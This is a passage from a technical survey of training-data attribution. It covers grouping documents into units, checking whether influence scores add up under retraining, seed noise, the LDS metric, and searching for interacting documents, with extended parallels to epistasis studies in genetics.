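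### Treating copies and sources as one unit

Near-duplicates usually belong in one unit because attribution questions are usually about their shared content rather than one particular copy. Grouping also makes that content easier to study. If ten copies are each included independently with probability one half, all ten are missing from about one training run in a thousand, compared with half of the runs if they are included or excluded as a group.

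Grouping also sharply reduces the number of combinations. A set of 100,000 documents has about 5 billion pairs and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, while 100 groups have 4,950 pairs and 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. That is still too many subsets to try, but a few hundred training runs can provide much more information about interactions among 100 groups than among 100,000 documents.

In the expansion that codes presence as 1 and absence as 0, a group's coefficient is the sum of its members' coefficients and all the interaction terms among them. For the redundant pair in the earlier table, this sum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6, and for the complementary pair it is 0 + 0 + 0.6. Both equal 0.6, so the group coefficient can't distinguish the two pairs.

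Whether that loss matters depends on what goes into the group. In the chained-addition example with four groups, the model needs C, D and at least one of A and B. Merging the redundant groups A and B into one unit reduces the interaction degree from four to three, and loses information only if someone wants to remove just one of them. If A and C are merged instead, perhaps because they come from the same website, adding or removing B never changes the result, because A is present whenever C is. An analyst would conclude that B is useless, although B could replace A if A were removed and C kept.

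Documents from one source are a natural unit when the decision is about the source, such as whether to license it. They also tend to share style, topics and errors. But a source can contain both helpful and harmful documents, so a group effect near zero may result from large effects that cancel. Matching text can also miss redundant documents, since Yu and colleagues' documents stated the same fact in different words.

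Researchers can also score small units and then test them as a group. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored individual sentences for their influence on 15 grammatical abilities. They excluded sentences that directly showed the construction being tested, then retrained without the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus. Accuracy fell by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points more than after removing matched random sentences, with a median of about 12. The top-ranked sentences therefore mattered as a group, but this does not show that their scores add up to the measured fall. Dai and colleagues had also rescaled the scores, so they cannot be read as effect sizes.

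### Linked variants and whole genes

Geneticists have a similar problem with neighbouring variants, which people tend to inherit together. They call this correlation linkage disequilibrium and measure it as P(AB) − P(A)P(B), the share of chromosomes carrying both variants minus the share expected if the variants were independent. If each variant is on half of all chromosomes and they always occur together, the value is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. No chromosome then carries only one of them, so v(A) and v(B) are never observed, and no analysis of those data can separate the two effects. Geneticists often keep one variant to represent the correlated block.

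Variants in linkage disequilibrium tend to occur together, but they are redundant only if their effects overlap. Even when their effects are separate, their correlation can cause a search for interactions to report false ones. In training data, including each document independently at random removes this correlation, but two copies of a page remain redundant however they are sampled.

Geneticists also test whole genes or regions. In a burden test, they count the rare variants that each person carries in a gene and check whether the count predicts the trait. This combines many weak signals, but variants with opposite effects cancel out. Other tests, such as the sequence kernel association test, add up the variants' squared scores so that the signs do not matter. A positive result from either kind of test links the gene to the trait but does not identify the variant responsible. Grouping variants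 by gene also reduces the number of possible pairs, from about 500 billion for a million variants to about 200 million for the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. The sum of scores and the sum of squared scores would also be useful for data sources, since a source with a small sum but a large sum of squares may contain documents with opposing effects.

### Matching the unit to the decision

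In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) recommend matching the unit of attribution to the unit of intervention. The right unit is then the smallest set of data someone might change, together with anything that has to change with it.

| Question | Unit | Retraining test |
|---|---|---|
| Which words taught the model to give this answer? | Predicted token | Mask the loss on those tokens |
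| What would redacting a name or passage do? | Span of text | Replace or delete the span |
| What does this document add to the rest of the corpus? | Single document | Remove only that document |
| What would the model lose without this content? | Document with its copies and paraphrases | Remove all of them |
| Is this source worth paying for? | Whole source | Train with and without the source |

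For a document with many copies, removing only that document and removing all the copies can give opposite answers.

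## Testing whether individual scores add up

Once the units are fixed, retraining without a group of them shows whether its members' scores add up to the group's actual effect. The test has four steps:

1. Choose groups that resemble the ones the decision concerns, in size and in content.
2. Train without each group, and on the full data, with several random seeds in each case.
3. Compare the measured effects with the summed scores, in size as well as in order.
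4. Compare the gaps with what seed noise alone would produce.

### Choosing the groups

Random groups make the test too easy, because removing a random 1% of the data removes both members of a given pair only once in 10,000 tries on average. Koh and colleagues tested coherent groups, made up of examples that shared a feature value, clustered together or all had high scores, and added random groups for comparison.

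Removing any group also leaves less data to train on, so a control group is useful. Dai and colleagues matched their random control sentences to the influential ones on length and word frequency. Each retrained model started from the same parameters as its reference model and saw the remaining data in the same order. They repeated the procedure for five initialisations. In total, this took 270 training runs and about 5,700 GPU-hours, for models with only 67 million parameters.

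Using smaller models is one way to reduce the compute these tests need. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets. The test losses of 57-million-parameter models generally correlated highly with those of 760-million-parameter models, which used 175 times as much compute. The correlation weakened on two of six test sets when the smaller models had 40 million parameters. These comparisons involved whole datasets rather than interactions, and a small model may never learn a skill that depends on two groups of data together.

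An auditor who has only the finished model cannot rerun its training. For this case, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model a little further with and without an example, and averaging the difference in outcome over seeds. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which may differ from what the example contributed in the original run.

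### Seed noise and the number of runs

Let σ² be the variance of the outcome between runs on the same data. The average of r runs has variance σ²/r. The estimated effect of a single removal is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is 2σ²/r. The double difference that measures an interaction combines four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/r. Measuring an interaction as precisely as the effect of a single removal therefore takes twice as many runs in each of twice as many conditions, or four times as many runs in total.

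Suppose σ is 0.3 in log-odds and each condition has ten runs. The summed scores predict that removing a group will lower the log-odds by 0.9, but the measured drop is 1.5. The standard error of the measured effect is 0.3 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.13, so the gap of 0.6 is more than four standard errors, and seed noise is very unlikely to explain it.

Such a gap shows that the scores do not predict the group effect, but the items may still act independently if the individual scores are wrong. One test is to split the group into halves A and B, and retrain without A, without B and without both. The interaction between the halves is the sum of the two separate effects minus the joint effect, and calculating it requires no attribution scores. The standard error of this interaction estimate would be 0.19 in this example. The split does not measure interactions inside either half.

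Retraining without each member separately would test additivity across the whole group, but the noise grows quickly with group size. For k members, the gap between the sum of their leave-one-out effects and the group effect has variance ((k − 1)² + k + 1)σ²/r. That is 4σ²/r for a pair and 92σ²/r for ten items. With ten items, most of the noise comes from the full-data average, which every leave-one-out effect shares. Training nine times as many full-data models as models in each other condition reduces the variance to 20σ²/r.

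Using the same seeds in every condition reduces variance if the resulting runs are positively correlated. If the correlation between any two conditions is c, the variances of the single removal and the double difference are both multiplied by 1 − c.

Noise can make a good attribution method look bad. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) explains poor results on leave-one-out tests this way. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so it takes many runs to see any change. The paper also describes removals that alter the spread of outcomes more than their average, an effect that averaging over seeds would miss. In a small regression task, the example whose removal moved the average prediction most was not the one whose removal changed the distribution most.

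### Correct ranking, wrong size

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers choose many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and retrain the model without each one. For each test example, they calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes, then average the correlations.

The LDS is a rank correlation, so it does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. For example, if four removals lower the outcome by 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 2.0, and the summed scores predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is correct, even though the largest effect is five times its prediction. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change the LDS. An error that is the same for every subset would not change it either. An equal interaction between every pair of examples causes such an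 error when the subsets are the same size, because each removal then eliminates the same number of pairs.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically why the LDS does not depend on the scale of the scores. If effects add, the LDS is approximately the cosine of the angle between the vector of estimated scores and the vector of exact scores, and multiplying either vector by a positive constant does not change that cosine. The paper proposes one method for recovering the scores themselves and another for achieving a high LDS, because the two goals call for different measurements.

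In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) had to rescale the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them against actual losses, because the predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. A test of additivity should therefore report the typical error in the outcome's units and the slope of measured effects against predicted ones, which is 1 if the sizes are right. It should also cover several group sizes, since errors from interactions usually grow with group size.

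### Results from removing groups

For logistic regression, the summed influence scores in the experiments of Koh and colleagues ranked groups well but mostly underestimated their effects. The reason is easiest to see for a group of k identical examples. The influence estimate uses the curvature of the loss on all the data, although removing the group also removes its share of that curvature. Koh and colleagues show that correcting for this gives

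effect ≈ influence estimate / (1 − kc)

where c is one copy's share of the curvature in the relevant direction. In the earlier example with ten numbers, each number supplies a tenth of the curvature. Removing five 0s therefore doubles the influence estimate of 0.50, which gives the correct answer of 1.00.

If this factor were the same for every group, the sums would rank the groups perfectly. The factor is largest when the remaining data contain little information about what the model learned from the removed examples. A group with an estimate of 0.5 that supplies 10% of the curvature has an effect of 0.56, while one with an estimate of 0.3 that supplies 80% has an effect of 1.5, so the sums rank them in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets where this happens, and others where the predicted and corrected effects had opposite signs.

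The tests on real data also included groups that arise naturally. When each group was the set of examples labelled by one automatic rule, the rank correlation was 1 to the precision reported. When each group was one crowdworker's contributions to a language dataset, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the test text.

The evidence for neural networks begins with the linear datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues. They reached a correlation above 0.99 by averaging 100 training runs on each held-out subset. A fair test requires this averaging. If seed noise and the choice of data contribute equally to the variance of single runs, even a perfect predictor has a correlation of only 0.71 with single runs, but 0.995 with averages of 100. The published correlation also pools many target images, so some of it comes from differences between easy and hard images. However,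 a plot of three randomly chosen images shows a strong linear relationship for each.

A harder test used the same datamodels to predict the effects of targeted removals from the full training set. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images, choosing those most similar to the target by several measures or those with the highest or lowest datamodel weights. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a dataset of satellite images. Because the groups were coherent, this is some of the best evidence for approximate additivity in deep networks. But the correlation again pools targets and group sizes, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, so it is less informative about the error for any one group. The largest groups were also only 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

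MAGIC removes two other sources of error. It eliminates seed noise by fixing the initialisation and data order, and it avoids approximation error by working backwards through every training step to compute the exact derivative of the final outcome with respect to each example's weight. Any remaining error must come from treating the outcome as linear in those weights. When a random 1% of the data was removed, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model. The predicted changes in outcome were also close in size to the actual ones. The best existing methods had an LDS of 0.25 on the image task and did no better than guessing on the language task.

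MAGIC becomes less accurate as the fraction of training examples removed grows to 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, which the linear approximation leaves out. The result is consistent with effects being nearly additive when few examples are removed and less so when more are. However, the examples were all removed at random, so the results do not show what happens when a whole cluster is removed. MAGIC also requires a training procedure whose result changes smoothly with the data weights, and some standard procedures must be modified first. Scoring each target takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

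Some tasks are much less additive. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, compared linear datamodels across several settings. The LDS was 0.76 when the items were robot-manipulation tasks in reinforcement learning, but 0.18 for a small transformer learning addition modulo 97. A model that allows interactions scored 0.30 on the addition task. The optimiser also mattered. On another arithmetic task, the linear model's LDS eventually dropped to 0.01 under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but stayed fairly steady with two training methods that favour flatter regions of the loss.

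A low LDS does not necessarily mean that training examples interact. Khaddaj and colleagues obtained an LDS of at most about 0.21 on ImageNet, a large image dataset, which they blamed on the limits of current estimation methods and the randomness of training.

### Estimating the linear error without fitting a datamodel

Fitting a linear datamodel to 50,000 examples can take hundreds of thousands of training runs. Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate how accurate the best possible linear datamodel would be, without having to fit one. Their method uses noise stability, which measures how similar the outcomes are for two overlapping training sets.

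The first of two random training sets includes each item with probability p. In the second, each item separately keeps its status from the first (present or absent) with probability ρ and is otherwise drawn afresh. A model is trained on each set, and the noise stability h(ρ) is the average product of the two models' outcomes over many such pairs of sets.

This average separates the terms of the outcome function by degree. In the Walsh expansion, adapted to the inclusion probability p, a term involving k items contributes its squared coefficient multiplied by ρᵏ, because each item in the term brings one factor of ρ. Writing Bₖ for the sum of the squared coefficients of all k-item terms gives

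h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

The best linear datamodel captures the constant and the single-item terms, so its mean squared error is B₂ + B₃ + …, which equals h(1) − B₀ − B₁. Fitting a low-degree polynomial to h at a few small values of ρ gives B₀ and B₁, and pairs of identical training sets give h(1).

For example, let p = ½ and v = z₁z₂, which is 1 if both items are present and 0 otherwise. Then h(ρ) = (1 + 2ρ + ρ²)/16, which gives B₀ = 1/16, B₁ = 2/16 and h(1) = 4/16. The best linear datamodel has an error of h(1) − B₀ − B₁ = 1/16.

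The number of runs that guarantees a given accuracy does not depend on the number of training examples, but it grows eightfold when the permitted error is halved. The two runs for h(1) should use separate seeds, because squaring the outcome of a single run would count seed noise as interaction.

Saunshi and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 test examples, with the margin as the outcome. For almost half of them, the estimated error was below 10% of the average squared margin. The fit was worst for examples near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

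Part of that pattern may come from the choice of denominator. The average squared margin includes B₀, the square of the average margin, so a confidently classified example gets a small relative error even if the data affect it in a complicated way. In the z₁z₂ example, the error is 25% of the average squared outcome and 33% of the variance. Adding 3 to every outcome reduces the first figure to 0.6% without changing the interaction. Dividing the error by the variance, which leaves out B₀, is a better way to measure whether the effects of data add up.

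### Why a good linear fit can hide interactions

In the function v = z₁z₂, neither item does anything alone, so the whole effect is an interaction. An additive model still fits it fairly well. If each item is present independently with probability p, item 1 raises the outcome by 1 when item 2 is present and by 0 when it is absent, or by p on average. The best additive fit therefore gives each item a weight of p. This fit explains a variance of 2p² × p(1 − p) out of a total of p²(1 − p²), a share of 2p/(1 + p).

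| Inclusion probability p | Weight of each item | Variance explained by the additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 95% |

When each item is included 90% of the time, the second is nearly always present, so the first seems to have a fixed effect of its own. If the two items are redundant, this happens at low inclusion rates instead, because the first seems to have its own effect when the second is usually absent.

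With more items, the fit can become almost perfect. Suppose there are 100 items and the outcome is the number of pairs present together, so that every pair has an interaction of 1 and no item has any effect alone. At 50% inclusion, an additive model explains 99.5% of the variance (a correlation of 0.997). Each item takes part in 99 interactions, and the model attributes their average combined effect to the item itself. The fit is this good only because all the interactions have the same sign. If each were randomly +1 or −1, the expected additive share would be about 67%, however many items there were.

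The near-perfect model still predicts the effect of removals poorly. It gives each item a weight of 49.5, so it predicts that removing ten items from the full set will lower the outcome by 495. The outcome actually falls by 945, because 945 pairs include at least one of the ten items. The ten leave-one-out effects add up to 990, which is much closer because they are measured from the full dataset.

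Saunshi and colleagues give a general bound on the error of such a prediction. At 50% inclusion, the predicted average effect of deleting ten items can be off by up to 32 times the linear datamodel's typical (root-mean-square) error. This worst-case bound is so loose because a random training set almost never lacks all ten items. Ilyas and colleagues measured effects that grew roughly in proportion to the number of images removed, or more slowly.

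### How regression weights absorb interactions

Zhang and colleagues derived what the weights of a linear datamodel contain when items interact. Their items are whole training tasks, but the argument applies to any units. Let sₖ be 1 if item k is present and 0 if not, and expand the outcome F around the full dataset, where every sₖ is 1:

F(s) ≈ F(1) + Σₖ gₖ(sₖ − 1) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ(sⱼ − 1)(sₖ − 1)

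Here gₖ is the first derivative of the outcome with respect to item k's weight, and Hⱼₖ is the second derivative with respect to the weights of items j and k. For two different items, Hⱼₖ is approximately their interaction when all the other data are present.

If items are included independently with probability p, the regression weight of item k is the covariance of sₖ with F, divided by the variance of sₖ. Each part of the expansion contributes separately:

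- The constant F(1) contributes nothing.
- The first-order terms contribute gₖ.
- An interaction with another item j contributes (p − 1)Hⱼₖ, because sⱼ − 1 equals p − 1 on average.
- The item's own second derivative contributes −½Hₖₖ, because (sₖ − 1)² is the same as 1 − sₖ when sₖ is 0 or 1.

Zhang and colleagues write the result as

βₖ ≈ gₖ + (p − 1) Σⱼ Hₖⱼ + ½(1 − 2p)Hₖₖ

where the sum includes j = k. Collecting the terms in Hₖₖ makes it easier to interpret:

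βₖ ≈ (gₖ − ½Hₖₖ) − (1 − p) × (the sum of Hₖⱼ over all other items j)

The first bracket is the leave-one-out effect of item k, to second order, so the regression weight is that effect minus (1 − p) times the item's total interaction with all other items. For v = z₁z₂, the leave-one-out effect is 1 and the interaction is 1, so the weight is 1 − (1 − p) = p, as before. For two redundant items, the leave-one-out effect is 0 and the interaction is −1, so the weight is 1 − p.

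Only part of each interaction enters the regression's error. The weights absorb the average, leaving Hⱼₖ(sⱼ − p)(sₖ − p), which has variance Hⱼₖ²p²(1 − p)². If each example is included with probability p = 0.9, an interaction of 1 leaves a variance of only 0.008. The derivation ignores third-order effects and assumes enough training runs to estimate the weights well.

The formula also suggests checking additivity by fitting datamodels at two inclusion probabilities. If effects add on the chosen scale, both fits should give the same weights, apart from noise. Otherwise, raising the inclusion probability from 50% to 90% should change an item's weight by 0.4 times its total interaction with the other items. The weight would still stay the same for an item with equal redundancy and complementarity, because the two cancel in the total.

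When interactions are close to zero, regression weights and influence scores estimate the same quantity. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on a simple classification task, where both had correlations of at least 0.97 with leave-one-out retraining. If both methods are accurate, their agreement is therefore some evidence of additivity near the full dataset.

### The same dispute in genetics

Geneticists have argued for years over what a good additive fit implies. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) reviewed studies of many traits and species. They found that additive variance, the part that the best additive fit explains, typically made up more than half of the genetic variance and often nearly all of it. Yet genes act through pathways and networks, where interactions should be common.

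Hill, Goddard and Visscher resolved this through the frequencies of genetic variants. At most variable sites in the genome, one version is much more common than the other, so most individuals share the same background at any given site. A variant's effect then looks nearly constant even if it depends on that background. For a trait equal to z₁z₂ in an organism with one copy of each gene, 67% of the variance is additive when both variants have a frequency of 0.5. When each has a frequency of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances, the additive share of the average variance is 90%.

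*Influence of Gene Interaction on Complex Trait Variation with Multilocus Models* (Mäki-Tanila and Hill, 2014) extended the argument to many genes. A variant's average effect includes a contribution from every interaction involving it, as in the example with 100 items, so interactions among many genes can add substantially to the additive variance. Mäki-Tanila and Hill concluded that interactions are unlikely to explain much of the variation in outbred populations, even where those interactions are important for understanding how genes work or cause disease.

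In *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, Huang and Mackay (2016) objected to drawing conclusions about gene action from such figures. They showed that models built from deliberately non-additive terms can also capture most of the genetic variance. The same effect appears with just two items. At 50% inclusion, an additive model explains 67% of the variance of z₁z₂. Because correlation is symmetric, the product z₁z₂ also explains 67% of the variance of the additive outcome z₁ + z₂. At 90% inclusion, both figures are 95%.

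Hill, Goddard and Visscher focused mainly on variation in existing populations, for which an additive model may be all a breeder needs. Someone planning to delete every document on a topic would learn more from a few retraining runs without those documents than from knowing that an additive model explains a high share of the variance.

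## Searching for interacting examples

Retraining can show whether two chosen documents interact, but usually nobody knows which pairs to choose. A set of 25,000 documents has about 312 million pairs. If none of them interacted and we tested each one at the usual 5% significance level, about 16 million would seem to interact by chance. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive in the whole search to 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pair. An estimated interaction must then be 6.4 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of the usual 2.

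The same training runs can provide data on all 312 million pairs. If each run includes each document with probability one half, then for any pair, about a quarter of the runs contain both documents, a quarter contain neither and half contain just one. Suppose one interaction explains a fraction q of the variance in outcomes that single effects leave unexplained. After R runs, the estimate of that interaction is typically √(qR) standard errors from zero, so it takes z²/q runs to have an even chance of passing a threshold of z standard errors.

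| Search | Number of tests | Threshold per test | Runs needed if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 380 |
| All pairs of 100 groups | 4,950 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 |
| All pairs of 1,000 documents | 499,500 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,800 |
| All pairs of 25,000 documents | 312 million | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4,100 |
| All triples of 25,000 documents | 2.6 trillion | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5,900 |

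Searching all the pairs takes only about 11 times as many runs as testing one pair. The number of runs depends more on the size of the interaction. An interaction that explains 0.01% of the variance takes about 410,000 runs to find, and the interaction between two documents among 25,000 may well explain less than that. Even 4,100 runs would take about 87,000 GPU-hours if each used as much compute as training one of Dai and colleagues' small models. Searching among groups helps mainly because groups have larger effects than single documents.

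### Pair scans and screening

In genetics, an exhaustive scan fits the same small regression to every pair of variants and tests whether α is zero:

trait = μ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + αx₁x₂ + noise

In *Detecting epistasis with the marginal epistasis test in genetic mapping studies*, Crawford, Zeng and colleagues (2017) searched for interacting pairs of genetic variants using gene-expression measurements from 462 people. Testing every pair among 1.2 million variants for each of about 16,000 genes was beyond their computing resources, so they paired only the variants close to each gene. This left 455,801,241 pairs to test, with a significance threshold of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 7,361 pairs were significant.

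A strict threshold also rejects many real interactions. *Systematic identification of cis-regulatory variants that cause gene expression differences* describes a yeast experiment that measured all four combinations for 342 pairs of variants. An estimated 34% or more of the pairs, or at least about 116, were non-additive. Only five passed the test individually, even though the threshold allowed up to a fifth of the reported pairs to be false positives. Finding few significant pairs is therefore weak evidence that effects add.

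A common shortcut is to test pairs only among variants that have a clear effect of their own. Keeping 1,000 of 25,000 documents this way would remove more than 99.8% of the pairs, but it would miss documents that matter only in combination. In the yeast experiment, two variants near the gene DAD2 had no significant effect separately, but together they clearly raised the gene's activity.

For training data, which interactions a screen misses depends on how it measures single effects. A screen based on leave-one-out effects would discard both members of a redundant pair. A screen based on average effects in random halves of the data could keep both the redundant and the complementary pair from the earlier table, since all four items score 0.3. If the random subsets include 90% of the data instead, the average effect of a redundant item falls to 0.06. Larger sets of copies are harder to detect.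 If any one of ten copies is enough to raise the outcome by 0.6, each copy changes the outcome only when the other nine are absent, so its average effect in random halves is about 0.001.

### Testing one item against all the others

Crawford and colleagues proposed testing whether a variant interacts with anything at all before looking for its partners. Their marginal epistasis test, MAPIT, has four steps:

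1. Write the trait as the variant's own effect, plus the effects of all the other variants, plus the variant's interaction with each of them, plus noise.
2. Assume that the interactions are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. There are too many to estimate one by one, but the data can still reveal their variance.
3. Estimate that variance and test whether it is zero.
4. Repeat for the next variant.

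This takes one test per item, so the significance threshold for 25,000 documents would be 2 × 10⁻⁶. The evidence for the test comes from genetics, so using it on training data is a proposal here. Retraining runs would take the place of people, and documents the place of variants. If effects add, two runs with similar data tend to have similar outcomes, whether or not they both contain document k. If k interacts with other documents, the similarity in outcomes is stronger when both runs contain k or both lack it, and weaker when only one contains it. MAPIT uses this difference to estimate the variance due to k's interactions. Positive and negative interactions both add to this variance, whereas they can cancel when one compares datamodels fitted at two inclusion probabilities.

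Pooling a document's interactions only helps if there are many of them. Let h be the share of variance that all of the document's interactions explain together. If each of R runs includes each of n documents independently at random, the estimate of h has a standard error of roughly √(2n)/R. For 25,000 documents, the marginal test needs about 1,050/h runs, or 10,500 if h is 10%. If the document has m equally strong partners, each interaction explains h/m of the variance and a pair scan needs 41m/h runs. The marginal test therefore takes fewer runs only if the document has more than about 25 partners. With 100 groups instead of 25,000 documents, three partners are enough.

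Simulations by Crawford and colleagues showed a similar pattern. The pair scan did better when each of ten central variants had 10 or 20 partners, and MAPIT did better when each had 50 or 100. For training data, the marginal test would be good at finding a set of formatting examples that changes the effect of many other documents, but poor at finding isolated pairs of near-copies.

MAPIT does not identify the partners, so a second search is needed to find them. In the gene-expression data, testing pairs among the 2,500 variants with the strongest marginal results found almost as many significant pairs as the full scan. *Natural variation in the regulation of neurodevelopmental genes modifies flight performance*, a study of fruit flies, instead tested the variants that passed MAPIT against all 1,901,174 variants in the dataset, which can find partners that did not pass MAPIT themselves.

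The original method is also slow. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction* (Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version, FAME, which approximates the largest matrix calculations with 100 random vectors. MAPIT took more than three days on data from 20,000 people with 10,000 variants, while FAME can process 500,000 people and about 500,000 variants in around six hours. Fu and colleagues applied FAME to 53 traits in almost 300,000 people, testing only variants already known to affect a trait. They found 16 significant combinations of variant and trait. A second group of people had enough trait data to retest five of these, and all five replicated.

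In these 16 cases, a variant's interactions explained on average about 12 times as much variance as its own effect. The correlation between the two was only 0.02, so the size of a variant's own effect did not predict the size of its interactions. Although 16 selected cases are not many, this is another reason to be wary of screening by single effects. In a follow-up on a variant linked to liver disease, two specific partners accounted for less than 1% of the total variance explained by its interactions, so most of its partners remain unidentified.

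Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, test whether each variant interacts with a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many other variants. They found 144 interactions, affecting 52 of 97 traits. The equivalent for training data would be to test whether a document's effect depends on the outcome that an additive model predicts from the other documents. A curved outcome scale would produce this dependence for nearly every document, so the test could also reveal a badly chosen scale.

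### Starting from prior knowledge

Geneticists also use known biology to narrow the search. The sparse marginal epistasis test, from the research group lcrawlab, can leave out interactions that other genomic data suggest are irrelevant to the trait. *Whole genome sequencing reveals epistasis effects within RET for Hirschsprung disease* describes a search of only two gene regions, both already linked to this bowel disorder. The search found interactions near one of the two genes.

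Laboratory screens can work in the same way. Balvert and colleagues cite a study of melanoma cells that tested 1,191 gene pairs, chosen because the genes seemed functionally related or were paralogs (genes descended from copies of the same gene). Of these pairs, 109 (9%) affected the cells' fitness. Testing so few pairs keeps the Bonferroni threshold at 4 × 10⁻⁵.

Paralogs resemble near-duplicate documents, because either copy may be able to replace the other. Someone searching training data could choose pairs that state the same fact, which are likely to be redundant, and pairs that supply successive steps of an inference, which are likely to be complementary. Text-matching tools could find many pairs of the first kind, and a language model could suggest pairs of the second. This is also a proposal, and it would find only the kinds of interaction that someone had thought to look for.

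### False interactions from correlated data

In 2014, Hemani and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had detected and replicated epistasis affecting gene expression in humans. Wood and colleagues replied the same year that the purely additive effects of variants missing from the data could explain the apparent interactions. Hemani and colleagues retracted their paper in 2021. According to Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021), the senior author said that new work had left the original interpretation "no longer fully valid". The *Retraction Note* (2021) records that one author, Greg Gibson, disagreed with the retraction.

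A small example shows how such a false interaction, known as phantom epistasis, can arise. Suppose an unmeasured variant raises a trait by 1 and occurs on exactly those chromosomes that carry both of two measured markers, which themselves have no effect. In the data, the trait is unchanged when either marker occurs alone and higher by 1 when they occur together, so the regression gives an interaction of 1.

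The correlations in real genomes are weaker than this, but they still produce false interactions. De los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, combined real human genotypes with a simulated trait with only an additive cause. With 250,000 people and a variant that explained 1% of the trait's variance, tests at the 5% level found a false interaction up to 28% of the time. The rate was highest when the squared correlation between the two markers was between 0.1 and 0.2. The simulations also showed that testing only pairs below 0.1, as some studies do, is too lenient.

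Larger samples made the problem worse, because a phantom interaction is a real pattern in correlated data and more data make it easier to detect. In these simulations, phantom interactions disappeared when the markers were uncorrelated or on different chromosomes. But distance may not fully prevent them, since the retraction note cites a 2021 paper by Hemani and colleagues on phantom epistasis between unlinked variants. For variants close together, *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* concludes that there is no reliable way to tell true interactions from false ones.

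Randomising the training data solves most of this problem. If each document is included independently at random, a third document C is equally likely to be present whether or not A and B are. Some correlations still occur by chance, but these add only noise, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. The problem can return when someone compares existing models whose training sets were not randomised, or when a data-cleaning step keeps C only if both A and B are present.

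Pooling runs from different experiments can also create false interactions. Suppose half the runs include each document with probability 0.5 and have an outcome of 0, while the other half use probability 0.9 and a better training recipe, and have an outcome of 1. The documents have no effect. Runs containing both A and B mostly come from the second experiment, so their average outcome is 0.76. The average is 0.26 for runs with just one of the two documents and 0.04 for runs with neither. The apparent interaction is 0.76 − 0.26 − 0.26 + 0.04, or about 0.27. Analysing each experiment separately, or adding a term for the experiment to the regression, removes this false interaction.

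The genetic equivalent is population structure, where variants differ in frequency between groups of people. Balvert and colleagues simulated traits with only additive effects in a structured population, and a standard scan of variant pairs found many false interactions. Adjusting the trait for the main patterns of ancestry eliminated the excess false interactions. The researchers note that several widely used programs for detecting epistasis have no such correction built in.

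### Why genetic searches have found so little

The review by Balvert and colleagues came out of a 2023 workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands, attended by 41 specialists. Besides the number of combinations and population structure, it gives several reasons why searches for epistasis have largely failed to account for missing heritability, the inheritance that known variants leave unexplained:

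- Many methods look only for pairs, and exhaustive searches rarely go beyond four variants at a time.
- Flexible models such as neural networks can represent any interaction, but extracting an explicit description of it takes further steps.
- When variants interact, a small change in how common one of them is can make its single effect much harder to replicate in another population.
- Studies use different definitions of epistasis and different measures of confidence, which makes their results hard to combine.

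Balvert and colleagues recommend correcting every analysis for population structure. They also recommend using simplified experimental systems, known biology and earlier findings to guide the search, but warn that an interaction found in a model organism may depend on that organism's genetic background. They want a shared database of interactions with minimum reporting standards, ideally including tested pairs that do not interact.

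Much of this advice would also apply to training data. The chained-addition task of Heidari and colleagues could serve as a simplified system, because its redundant and complementary groups are known in advance. A search method that cannot find those groups is unlikely to work on web text. Published results would be more useful if they included the pairs that showed no interaction, as well as the inclusion probability, the outcome scale and the number of runs.

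### Sparse recovery with boosted trees

Random subsets can also be analysed without testing pairs one at a time. The Walsh expansion of a function of n items has 2ⁿ coefficients, but if only a few are large and each of those involves few items, the function can be estimated from far fewer runs. Sparse Fourier recovery methods rely on this. One of them, SPEX, explains a language model's output by masking random parts of its input. With 100 parts, it needs about 20,000 outputs to find interactions among up to five of them. That may be practical when each measurement is one pass through a trained model, but it is much less so when each is a training run.

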